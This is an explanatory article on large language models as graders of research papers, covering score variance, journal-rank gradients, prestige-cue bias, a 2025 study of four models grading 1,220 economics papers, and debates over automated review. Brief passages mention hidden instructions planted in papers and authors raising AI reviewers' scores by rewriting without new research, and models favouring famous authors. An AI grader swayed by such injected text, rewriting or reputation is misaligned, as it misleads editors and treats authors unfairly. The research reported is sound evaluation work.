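# How Language Models Differ as Graders of Research: Journal Prestige, AI-Written Papers and the Choice of Evaluator

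## Language models as graders and the two meanings of sensitivity to journal prestige

In peer review, journals and conferences ask other researchers, called referees, to judge a paper before publication. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text and then tuned to follow written instructions, now do part of this work. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a count in which a detection program classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as entirely AI-written. A model can also act as a grader, giving a paper a number meant to express how good it is. The choice of grader matters because two graders can put the same paper on opposite sides of an acceptance line.

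### How a model grades a paper

To grade a paper with a language model, a researcher converts it to plain text and sends it to the model with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions giving the role to play, the qualities to judge and the scale to use. The researcher then takes the number from the model's reply. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,220 economics papers in which the prompt told the model to act as a reviewer for a leading economics journal. The scale ran from 1 (definite reject) through 3 (major revision) and 4 (minor revision) to 6 (accept as is), with a line of explanation for each step.

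Studies prompt the model in different ways. Lu and colleagues used three plain sentences to ask for a report, a recommendation, four scores out of 10 (originality, significance, correctness, exposition) and an overall score out of 100. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) puts the grading scale in the system instructions, which the model receives before the user's text. The user then supplies only a title and abstract with the request "Score this journal article". The paper discusses earlier work which found, oddly, that ChatGPT scored best from the title and abstract, without the full text. It infers that ChatGPT guesses a suitable score instead of evaluating the research. That may not hold for other models, but a plausible score doesn't prove that a model has read the paper carefully.

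A model can also give the same paper different scores when the prompt is unchanged. It builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token, and the software then draws one according to those probabilities. If "3 stars" has a probability of 0.6 and "2 stars" has 0.4, about six in ten runs will give three stars and the rest will give two. If the provider discloses the probabilities, a researcher can instead calculate the weighted average, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 stars.

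A language model can give the same paper different scores when it grades it more than once. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had six models review each of ten papers ten times. On a scale of 1 to 10, the standard deviation of the scores for one paper was about half a point for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Review Arcade* (2026) reran four models with downloadable weights three times, and at least one run gave a different score for 40.5% of papers. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, removes only some of this variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate at which repeated trials flipped a verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Small numerical differences in the provider's computing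 probably cause the remaining flips.

Researchers therefore average scores over several runs. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took three runs per paper for their main scores, and Lu and colleagues took four, each in a fresh session. If the runs are independent, averaging four of them halves the random error. But averaging does not correct a grader that is consistently too generous. Sunkavalli (2026) writes that "replication sharpens a biased number" in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of twelve models marking school essays.

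### Journal placement as a yardstick

Checking whether a grade is good requires something to compare it with. Some computer science conferences publish their referees' scores, so grades can be compared with those directly. Economics and finance journals keep referee reports confidential, and outsiders can see only the decision. Lu and colleagues therefore recorded whether a conference paper appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used the rank of the journal in which a paper had already been published.

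That rank comes from RePEc (Research Papers in Economics), a bibliographic database whose website, IDEAS, ranks journals, authors and institutions. The aggregate journal ranking combines six citation measures. Four are variants of the impact factor, which is roughly the number of citations a journal receives per article. They differ in whether they give extra weight to citations from influential journals and whether they discount older citations. The other two are the h-index (the largest number h such that h articles have at least h citations each) and a "Euclidian" score, which gives heavily cited articles more weight. RePEc dropped downloads and abstract views from the journal ranking in March 2023, according to its *Recent changes to documentation*. The rankings change monthly and carry the notice "All data is experimental". Rank 1 is the highest, so a larger number means a less prestigious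 journal.

Economists also speak of the "top five" journals: the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. This grouping is a convention and does not match the first five journals in the RePEc table. In February 2025 *Econometrica* ranked first there, but the *Review of Economic Studies* ranked 13th, behind journals outside the group such as the *Journal of Finance*.

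Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed the job histories of tenure-track economists hired by the 35 leading US departments and found that publishing in the top five economics journals had a powerful influence on who received tenure. Three top-five articles were associated with a 370% increase in the rate of receiving tenure, compared with candidates who had published about as much but not in those journals. This figure comes from a summary, also titled *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, by CEHD, the Chicago research centre that Heckman directs. Yet Heckman and Moktan call the top-five screen "far from reliable", since a substantial share of influential work appears elsewhere. Journal rank is therefore more useful for judging the average of many papers than for judging any single one.

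### What the referee can see

In single-blind review, which most economics journals use, the referees know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not learn who the referees are. Double-blind, or anonymous, review is meant to hide the authors' names from the referees too, but most economics manuscripts circulate online before submission, so a curious referee can usually find the names.

To blind a submission for a language model, researchers remove the authors' names, their affiliations and the journal from the text before giving it to the model. The published paper may still be in the model's training data, so researchers choose papers newer than that data. Lu and colleagues also tested for this problem by asking GPT-4o whether each paper had appeared in a journal. For 90% of the papers, it answered that it did not know, even when the question included the authors' names.

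### Two meanings of "sensitive to prestige"

With the journal hidden, a researcher can grade many papers from journals of known rank and measure how quickly the scores fall as rank worsens. This is the rank gradient. If a straight line fits well enough, the relation is

score = *a* − *b* × rank,

where *b* is the gradient and *a* fixes the overall level. A grader with *b* near zero gives papers from the 90th journal much the same scores as papers from the 10th.

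The prestige cue effect comes from a different experiment. Here the researcher holds one paper fixed, grades it blind, grades it again with a famous name, institution or journal on the front, and subtracts:

cue effect = score with the label − score without it,

averaged over papers. The gradient compares different papers under the same conditions; the cue effect compares a paper with itself.

Researchers have run versions of the cue experiment on people for decades. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes how Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented obscure ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review again, and referees rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. Some of those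 rejections may reflect ordinary disagreement between referees, since the study had no matching set of articles resubmitted under the original affiliations. A 2017 experiment at the computer science conference WSDM did include a comparison group, and reviewers who could see the names favoured famous authors and institutions more than reviewers who judged the same papers without them.

Both a steep rank gradient and a large cue effect reward prestige, but only the gradient is compatible with good judgement. The gradient is measured with the journal hidden, so differences in score must come from the text. If papers in higher-ranked journals are better on average, a grader that can recognise quality will give them higher scores overall, and a flat gradient would suggest that it cannot. A steep gradient does not prove good judgement, because topic, polish and length may also vary with rank. In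 the cue experiment the paper is the same, so any gain from the label is unearned, and authors without a famous name or institution go without it.

Authors who have written good papers may well tend to write more of them, but this is a weak defence of the cue effect in grading, because the grader already has the paper and a bonus for past success makes the next success easier whatever the new work contains. The defence is much stronger when a person is being judged. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four smaller models score candidates for jobs, grants and loans. Otherwise identical candidates scored 1.94 points higher out of 10 with a publication in *Nature* than with one in a peripheral journal, and the gain ranged from 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a *Nature* article is a real achievement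 for a researcher, so the result shows that models react strongly to a journal's name and provides much less evidence about whether the reaction is unfair.

Measuring the effect of a cue requires holding the paper fixed. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) compares ratings of submissions whose authors could be found through a preprint with those of submissions whose authors could not. The findable authors also came from more reputable institutions, so the gap in ratings is an upper bound on the effect of reputation. A simulation avoided this problem by showing AI reviewers the same manuscript under different reputations.

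The two quantities also need not rise or fall together. In the 1,220-paper study, LLaMA 3.3 responded least to hidden journal rank but raised its grades for famous authors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku followed rank closely and gave famous authors no measurable bonus. Calling a grader "sensitive to journal prestige" could therefore be praise or criticism, depending on which experiment the phrase refers to.

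### Severity, slope and ordering

Two graders can also agree about which papers are better and still lead to opposite decisions. In an invented example, three papers from journals ranked 90th, 50th and 10th are graded blind on the scale of 1 to 6, with a cut-off of 4.5 for sending a paper on to human referees.

| | Paper 1 (rank 90) | Paper 2 (rank 50) | Paper 3 (rank 10) | Average | Papers above 4.5 |
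|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | none |
| Grader B | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 | all |

Graders A and B rank the papers in the same order, but their severity, or how low or high they score on average regardless of the paper, differs by 2.2 points. They also differ in slope, which is how far apart a grader scores weaker and stronger papers. Over 40 places of journal rank, A's scores change by 0.5 points and B's by 0.1. The same cut-off rejects every paper when A grades and none when B does.

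Multiplying B's usual scores by 5 and subtracting 25 gives A's usual scores exactly, but it also multiplies B's random error by 5. Suppose each score varies around its usual value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one run per paper, A will place Paper 2 above Paper 3 about 24% of the time, and B about 44% of the time. Averaging four runs lowers A's figure to 8% but B's only to 39%. A shallow slope does no harm if the grader's scores also vary very little between runs, so the spread between papers needs to be compared with the spread between runs. Narrow spreads occur in practice. For example, the overall scores that Lu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

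Real models can differ in severity as much as those in the invented example. Macharla Vasu and colleagues reworded 504 ICLR papers, half of them accepted by the conference and half rejected. The average score was about 3.6 from GPT-5.5 and 8.0 from Qwen3 VL, against an acceptance threshold of 4.5. The usual statistics can miss such differences because correlation ignores a constant offset between graders. Sunkavalli's twelve models all correlated with human marks on Brazilian exam essays at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays spanned 219 points out of 1,000.

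Severity is also the easiest of the three to change by rewording the prompt. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, graded 7,083 ICLR submissions with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, under ten sets of instructions. Scores under the basic review form averaged 1.46 points above those of the human reviewers on a ten-point scale. Instructions that stressed selectivity, including a rule to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut this average gap to 0.20. The typical gap on an individual paper was still 0.94, much larger than the average gap because scores above and below the human ones cancel out in the average. The rank correlation with human scores, which measures agreement on ordering alone, rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. A further version, which added past score patterns and told the model to lower its first rating by about a point, reduced the average gap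 to 0.05, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321.

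## The 2025 experiment: four models grade 1,220 economics papers

The main evidence on how graders differ in economics comes from a project that began with one grader, GPT-4o mini, a cheap and widely used OpenAI model. In January 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released a study in which the model graded 30 papers. Nine came from three of the top five journals, nine from mid-ranked general journals such as the *European Economic Review*, and nine from journals that RePEc does not rank. OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length before it answers, wrote the other three with instructions to match top-five standards.

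Most earlier work on AI in peer review had used observational data, so the team ran an experiment. They presented each paper under 30 author names, each combined in turn with nine universities and with no university, which made 9,000 versions. A blind copy of each paper brought the total to 9,030. GPT-4o mini assessed every version three times, for 27,090 evaluations in all, on ten questions ranging from the chance of passing an editor's first screening to the chance of contributing to a Nobel Prize.

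GPT-4o mini separated the three groups of journals well, but its 27,090 evaluations covered only 30 texts. Grading one paper under 300 different labels helps measure the effect of the labels but adds no evidence about the journal that published it, so the comparison between groups rested on nine papers in each. Three of the papers from unranked journals had also been online since 2022, so they could have been in GPT-4o mini's training data. And because the experiment used only one grader, it couldn't show whether another would have given the same results.

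### The larger sample

The researchers then widened the study, and Achiwaranguprok joined as a fourth author. They kept GPT-4o mini and added Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemma 3 27B from Google and LLaMA 3.3 70B from Meta. Anyone can download and run Gemma and LLaMA, but the other two are available only through their makers' services. The paper names the models inconsistently. Its abstract names GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, and a footnote on how much text each grader can take in refers to LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The methods section, which describes what the team ran, lists the four models above.

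The new sample had 1,220 papers. Of these, 1,000 were recent papers from 100 journals in the RePEc ranking, ten from each. The team left out conference proceedings, journals outside economics, journals of very short articles, and journals that publish mainly surveys, such as the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Another 100 papers came from ten journals that RePEc does not rank and that for-profit open-access publishers run. Six AI models wrote the remaining 120, each producing five papers in each of four fields.

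Most of the human-written papers were published between late 2024 and early 2025, after the graders' training data ended. The training data may still have included earlier versions, because economists often post working papers years before publication.

The team numbered the 100 ranked journals from 1 to 100 and used these numbers, rather than the journals' RePEc ranks, for most of its results. *Econometrica* is first in both, but the *Journal of Wine Economics*, 99th in the sample, was 521st in the full RePEc table of February 2025. The sample's top 25 journals all lie within the first 36 places of the RePEc table, while its bottom 25 are spread between places 246 and 531. Grades that fell in a straight line against the sample's numbering would therefore fall steeply at first and then nearly level off against the RePEc ranks. The researchers plotted the grades against both sets of ranks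 and found that grades fell as rank worsened in each case.

A revised version is due to appear in *Economica*, a general economics journal that ranks 53rd in the sample. Lu and colleagues list it under a new title, *Large Language Models and Human Judgement in Scientific Peer Review*. Their summary gives the same two main results as the 2025 version: grades follow the prestige of the journal, and some models raise their grades for prominent authors and institutions.

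### From prompts to gradients

Each grader read the full text of each blinded paper. The first prompt asked for the top-five rating, the verdict of a referee at a top-five journal on a scale of 1 to 6, where 2 meant rejection with an option to resubmit and 5 meant very minor revision. The second prompt asked for scores out of 10 for originality, rigour, scope and impact, and for how likely it was that an AI had written the paper. The team ran both prompts three times with every grader at its default temperature, for a total of 29,280 evaluations (1,220 papers × 4 graders × 3 runs × 2 prompts).

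The second prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, appears to contain a copying error. Under the heading "Impact", it asks the grader to rate a paper's *originality* on a scale from "Minimal impact" to "Maximum impact". If the graders received this wording, it is unclear what their impact scores measure.

To get from grades to gradients, the researchers fitted the same equation separately for each grader:

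score = *μ*(rank) + *β*₁ × length + *β*₂ × length² + field + error.

Here *μ*(rank) is the average score at a given journal rank, and it can take any shape. The two length terms allow longer papers to score higher up to a point and lower beyond it. The field term allows a grader to score finance papers, for example, higher than papers on labour markets.

They estimated *μ* with binned averages, sorting the 1,000 ranked papers by journal rank, cutting the list into 100 groups of ten, and plotting each group's average score after adjusting for length and field. Each journal had ten papers, so each group is in effect one journal. They then drew a smooth curve through the 100 points to show the overall shape. For formal tests, they used only a handful of wider groups, choosing the number by a rule that balances detail against random error.

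The length adjustment matters a great deal. Papers in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* averaged about 20,500 words and those in the *Journal of Wine Economics* about 8,400, so a grader that simply gave longer papers higher grades would appear to recognise good journals. On average, grades did rise with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. The coefficients from the experiment with author names imply that going from 10,000 to 15,000 words adds roughly 0.4 points to a grade from Claude, which is about what a paper loses by coming from a journal ranked 26–50 instead of one in the top 25. For GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, the same extra length adds about 0.2 points. But some of the extra pages contain proofs and robustness checks that make a paper better, and the adjustment also removes whatever they added to its grade.

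The paper's margins of error for the gradients may be too narrow. The researchers treated the errors for papers in the same journal as unrelated because the graders could not see the journal. But papers in the same journal have the same journal rank, and they also share editors, topics and a house style, which all affect the text. If those shared traits affect the grades, the sample provides less evidence than 1,000 independent papers would, though more than 100 would.

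### Severity and the shape of the gradients

LLaMA's average grade was 5.72, close to "accept as is". Claude averaged 4.77, Gemma 3.74 and GPT-4o mini 3.69. All four were prompted to act as reviewers for a top-five journal, yet 950 of the 1,000 ranked papers came from journals outside the top five. For more than 90% of the ranked papers, no grader recommended rejection (a score of 1 or 2).

Pataranutaporn and colleagues offer two explanations for these high scores. The graders may judge most published papers good enough to revise, or they may give high scores to everything. The scores were probably also higher because the papers had already been revised in response to referees, which left less to criticise than in a fresh submission. None of this explains why LLaMA's average was two points above GPT-4o mini's, because both models read the same texts.

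All four models give lower grades, on average, to papers from lower-ranked journals. For each model, the team rejected the hypothesis that grades are unrelated to journal rank (p < 0.001) and found no sign that grades rise again anywhere down the ranking. The pattern also appears within nearly every field, so it does not come from one field having both better journals and a style that the models prefer.

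In the plots, grades from GPT-4o mini and Gemma appear to fall quickly among the leading journals and then level off, while those from Claude and LLaMA fall more evenly. Formal tests support this difference only weakly. They do not reject a straight line for Claude (p = 0.78), LLaMA (p = 0.87) or GPT-4o mini (p = 0.21). Only Gemma's grades show some evidence of a bend (p = 0.08), and it falls short of the usual 5% standard.

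LLaMA's grades varied least with journal rank, perhaps partly because its average was only 0.28 points below the maximum of 6. A grader that gives a good paper a 6 cannot give an excellent one a higher score, even if it can tell the two apart. But this limit probably doesn't fully explain the result, because LLaMA's scores for originality, rigour and scope, each on a separate 10-point scale, also barely changed from the best journals to the worst. Gemma's scores varied most with rank, especially for originality, rigour and impact.

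The paper suggests that this explains why Gemma did so well, arguing that originality and impact are among the strongest predictors of every grader's top-five rating. But its own regressions point to originality and rigour. For Claude, an extra point of rigour is associated with a top-five rating 0.51 higher, compared with 0.45 for originality and only 0.05 for impact. For Gemma, a higher impact score is associated with a slightly lower rating when the other scores are held fixed. Each grader's four scores together explain only 21% to 28% of the variation in its own top-five ratings.

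To test how much of a paper Gemma needs, the team gave it between 0.1% and 100% of the text. For a paper of average length, 0.1% is about twelve words, roughly a title, and 1% is about 120 words, roughly a short abstract. At these lengths, Gemma's grades stayed near 3.0 whatever the journal. With half the text or all of it, the average rose to between 3.5 and 4.0 and a clear slope by journal prestige appeared. This is some evidence against the worry that Gemma recognised papers from its training data and remembered their journals, because it could probably have done that from the title. The result also differs from the earlier finding that ChatGPT scored research best from the title and abstract. The researchers tested only Gemma this way, so the result provides little evidence about how the other three models reach their grades.

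### Which grader follows journal rank most closely?

The paper is inconsistent about which models are most sensitive to journal rank. Its introduction names GPT-4o mini and Gemma, while its abstract and conclusion name Claude and Gemma. This matters in practice because the paper proposes that editors screen submissions using quality grades from a model such as Gemma or Claude.

The numbers for a check come from the team's second experiment, which tested how author names and institutions affect grades. It used 330 papers, three from each of the 110 journals, with 27 versions of each: one blind, 20 with different author names and six with different universities. Each grader graded all 8,910 versions once. The regression estimates how far grades for each group of journals fall below those for journals ranked 1–25, holding length, field and the author label fixed. In the table below, the averages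 and standard deviations come from the main experiment and the gaps from the 330-paper one.

| Grader | Average grade | Standard deviation | Gap, ranks 26–50 | Gap, ranks 51–75 | Gap, ranks 76–100 | Last gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.69 | 0.58 | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.465 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.77 | 0.69 | 0.417 | 0.351 | 0.609 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.74 | 0.77 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.584 | 0.76 |
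| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 5.72 | 0.56 | 0.131 | 0.086 | 0.268 | 0.48 |

The gap in points between the top and bottom groups is largest for Claude, followed by Gemma, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, which agrees with the abstract. But Gemma's grades also vary more than the other models' grades. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's grades corrects for this and moves GPT-4o mini ahead of Gemma, with Claude still first and LLaMA still last.

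The better unit depends on the purpose. If an editor sets a fixed cut-off, the gap in points determines how differently papers from strong and weak journals fare. The standardised gap matters more if the editor sends on the best 50 papers, whatever their scores. However, the standardised gap can make a grader look worse for detecting real differences in quality between papers in the *same* journal. A grader's standard deviation includes everything that moves its grades, so detecting those differences increases the standard deviation and shrinks the standardised gap.

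The differences between the leading three models are too small to settle their order. The standard errors on the gaps between the top and bottom groups are about 0.1 points, so the 95% ranges are about 0.42 to 0.80 for Claude, 0.36 to 0.81 for Gemma and 0.30 to 0.63 for GPT-4o mini. A direct test of the differences between models might separate them more clearly, because all four graded the same papers and some of the error would cancel, but Claude's lead over Gemma is only 0.025 points. It is safer to conclude that Claude, Gemma and GPT-4o mini follow journal rank about equally well and that LLaMA follows it less.

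Combining figures from two experiments also adds some uncertainty. The standard deviations come from a larger set of papers, apparently including AI-written ones, and each grade is an average of three runs. The gaps come from papers that carried a name or a university in 26 of their 27 versions. Every paper carried the same labels, so their effects cancel in comparisons between groups of journals, unless a famous name helps a paper from a weak journal more than one from a strong journal.

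This experiment doesn't show that editors could save money by running a grader once per submission instead of three times, though the researchers conclude this because the pattern by rank reappeared with one run per version. Their regression pools 27 grades for each paper, so random error averages out even more than it did in the main experiment. An editor who runs the grader once has only one grade and can't average out its random error.

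A gap of 0.8 standard deviations still leaves a lot of overlap. If grades in both groups followed bell curves with the standard deviations in the table, a randomly chosen paper from the top 25 journals would outscore one of the same length and field from the bottom 25 about 71% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 73% with Claude and 70% with Gemma, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for LLaMA would be about 63%, though its grades are too close to the maximum for a bell curve to describe them well. The gaps between journal groups are also small compared with the differences in severity between models. The largest journal gap is 0.61 points, with Claude, whereas replacing LLaMA with GPT-4o mini lowers the average paper's grade by 2.03 points.

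### Papers from unranked journals

In the main experiment, every grader scored papers from unranked journals between about 0.8 and 1.2 points below papers from the top 25 journals, while the groups ranked 26–100 were generally within about half a point of the top 25. The gaps were larger in the 330-paper experiment, from 1.01 points for LLaMA to 1.45 for Gemma.

Those larger figures need an adjustment because the team put all ten unranked journals in a field category called "Others", where the only ranked journals are six that mostly publish econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. All four graders scored econometrics papers higher than papers in applied microeconomics, the regression's baseline category. The published drop therefore compares papers from unranked journals with high-scoring econometrics papers. Adding the field effect back gives the drop relative to an applied microeconomics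 paper of the same length from a top-25 journal.

| Grader | Published drop | Drop relative to applied microeconomics | The same in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.185 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.443 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.445 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.009 | 0.86 | 1.53 |

LLaMA no longer looks like the weakest grader. Its adjusted drop for papers from unranked journals is more than three times its gap between the top and bottom groups of ranked journals, and relative to the spread of its own scores, the drop is larger than GPT-4o mini's or Gemma's. There are only 30 such papers, so the exact order of the models means little, but LLaMA clearly can mark a paper down when the text is weak enough. It mostly fails to distinguish papers in the 10th-ranked journal from papers in the 90th, which may not matter much to an editor who only wants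 to catch the weakest submissions.

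## Four views on what to do when graders disagree

At the same cut-off, LLaMA would pass many papers that GPT-4o mini would reject, so an editor using a grader has to decide how to handle the difference. Researchers have proposed four approaches: choose the best grader for each task, use graders only for technical checks, not use them for verdicts until someone has tested them properly, or train new graders on a field's own publishing decisions.

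### Choosing a grader for each task

Because the models differ, Pataranutaporn and colleagues would give each task to the models that do it best. They take the rank gradients as evidence that graders can recognise quality from the text, and they would have an editor use Gemma or Claude to judge quality, and GPT-4o mini together with Gemma to spot AI-written papers.

They support the proposal with a mathematical model of desk rejection, an editor's decision to turn a paper down without sending it to referees. In the model, a busy editor skims each submission and forms an impression that mixes a rough sense of its merit with a bonus for well-known authors. The graders replace the rough sense of merit with a composite:

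score = *ω*₁ × quality score + *ω*₂ × authenticity score,

where the weights *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ set how much each part counts. The editor can make two mistakes, rejecting a good paper or passing a bad one. How often they happen depends on the separation

Δ = (*μ*_good − *μ*_bad) / *σ*,

the gap between the average scores of good and bad papers divided by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose half of all submissions are good, both mistakes cost the same, and scores follow bell curves. With the best possible cut-off, a separation of 0.8 puts about 34% of papers on the wrong side, and a separation of 1.6 about 21%.

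The graders reduce mistakes in this model only if they separate papers better than the editor does, and the experiment did not measure how well editors separate papers on a first skim. A separation of 0.8 is roughly what the three leading graders showed between the top and bottom groups of ranked journals, so a single grader would still make many mistakes.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues want people to keep assessing rigour, context and possible fraud rather than let graders decide alone. They accept that many articles in top journals are cited less than articles in mid-ranked ones, and they ask editors to set the cut-off using their own judgement instead of taking the 1-to-6 scale literally. They would also remove names and hidden instructions from every paper before grading.

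### Leaving importance to people

Lu and colleagues divide the grading by question instead of by model. In their finance sample, GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition predicted which papers the leading journals would publish, while its scores for originality and significance did not. They conclude that a model can take over the technical check and that people should judge a paper's contribution.

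This leaves people with the harder part of the job, judging importance. Lu and colleagues cite a guide for referees in which Berk and co-authors (2017) say that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. A grader that recognises only correctness is therefore checking for something most papers already have. In computer science, Liu and Shah (2023) similarly found that a model caught about half of the errors planted in short papers but was wrong more often than not when asked which of two abstracts was better.

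Lu and colleagues argue that importance depends on what a field run by people will value, which makes it "the margin the field cannot delegate". They do not claim that people judge importance well, since referees disagree widely about the same paper and journals have rejected papers that later became classics. A referee could use the model's report as a first reading to verify, an editor could use it to decide where referees should spend their time, and an author could run the check before submitting. Journals would then have to specify what reviewers may ask a model, instead of only allowing or banning its use.

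The argument about delegation would hold even if a grader became good at predicting which papers editors find important. The evidence from publication is narrower because it covers only two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, working from prompts. It does not rule out better results from a model trained for the purpose.

### No automated verdicts without testing

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say that any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of expert opinion that peer review brings together, and that authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. They argue that current models fail both conditions. They found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores on average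 after a language model had rewritten them without adding any research.

To study variety, they compared all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a detection program had classified them as fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise, a small difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

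A simulation with 60 of the papers produced larger differences. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. For reviews of the same paper, the averages were 0.811 for people and 0.882 for AI. The models also reused stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The gap between human and AI reviews grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so the AI reviews are alike in their criticisms as well as their summaries.

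Two reviewers who notice the same real flaw will also write similar reviews, so similarity isn't always a fault. The scores provide more direct evidence about grading. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues also tested which scores better predicted the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers with both kinds of review. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. But the decision-makers could see the reviews and may have discounted those that read as AI-written, which would lower the AI figure regardless of the quality of the scores.

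Their main argument concerns how errors combine. Human referees have different expertise and different biases, so some of their errors cancel when an editor puts several reports together. Models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, which do not cancel. If each of *n* graders makes errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

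*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With *ρ* = 0.5, averaging four graders reduces the typical error by only 21%, compared with 50% when the errors are unrelated. Even an unlimited number of graders would reduce it by only 29%. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The proposal of Pataranutaporn and colleagues is less affected by this problem because they mostly give different graders different tasks instead of averaging their answers to the same question.

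Baumann and colleagues also answer several objections. Human referees are biased too, but showing that AI is less biased would require a true measure of a paper's quality, and none exists. Models may improve, but that doesn't justify using ones that fail now, and a better model would still leave open who is accountable for a wrong decision. A ban on AI in reviewing may be impossible to enforce, but they don't ask for one, and they accept AI's help with tasks that people can check quickly, such as finding formatting errors or invented references.

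They want venues to test whether authors can manipulate an AI reviewing system, and to show that its false alarms are rare, before using it at scale. Some current tools for finding errors in papers have false-positive rates as high as 35%. They also want venues to publish the prompts and model versions. They cite the NeurIPS 2026 conference as a good example. It randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and senior committee members then judge the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

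### Training graders on a field's own decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) note in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that individual reviewers agree little better than chance, yet over decades a field's journals settle into a fairly stable order of prestige. They infer that a field's accumulated decisions contain standards that no single referee can fully put into words. No one can write such standards fully into a prompt, and Gong and colleagues argue that training models to please human raters also makes the models lenient.

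They therefore propose training graders on "institutional traces", the record of what a field published, where, and in which journal tier. They reduced each published article to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Field experts helped sort the journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on examples) to predict the tier from the pitch. They used between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples for each of eight social sciences, and training the cheapest commercial model cost about $10 per field.

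In their tests, small models trained this way placed new pitches more accurately than much larger models working from prompts. The trained models also tended to be more confident when they were right. An editor could therefore act on the confident predictions and send the remaining papers to people.

This challenges the view that only people can judge importance, because a pitch without methods or results leaves little to judge except importance. But Gong and colleagues train and test their graders on the same kind of label, the journal tier, which they call a proxy for a field's evaluation and not a true measure of quality. A model could do well by learning which topics and framings the leading journals have recently favoured, and it would then undervalue good work that looks different. If many journals adopted the same trained grader, they would share its errors, which is the danger Baumann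 and colleagues describe.

### How much human referees disagree

All four views compare graders with people, whose own verdicts vary a great deal. The usual measure of agreement between two referees is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the two referees agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each recommends acceptance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 measures of agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found an average kappa of 0.17.

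For example, suppose two referees each recommend accepting 30% of papers. They would agree by chance on 58% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on about 65%. If each recommends only 10%, chance agreement is already 82%, and the same kappa means they agree on 85%. Kappa can therefore be low even when agreement is quite high, if most verdicts are the same. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, recommends other versions of the statistic partly for this reason. By the measure it uses, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

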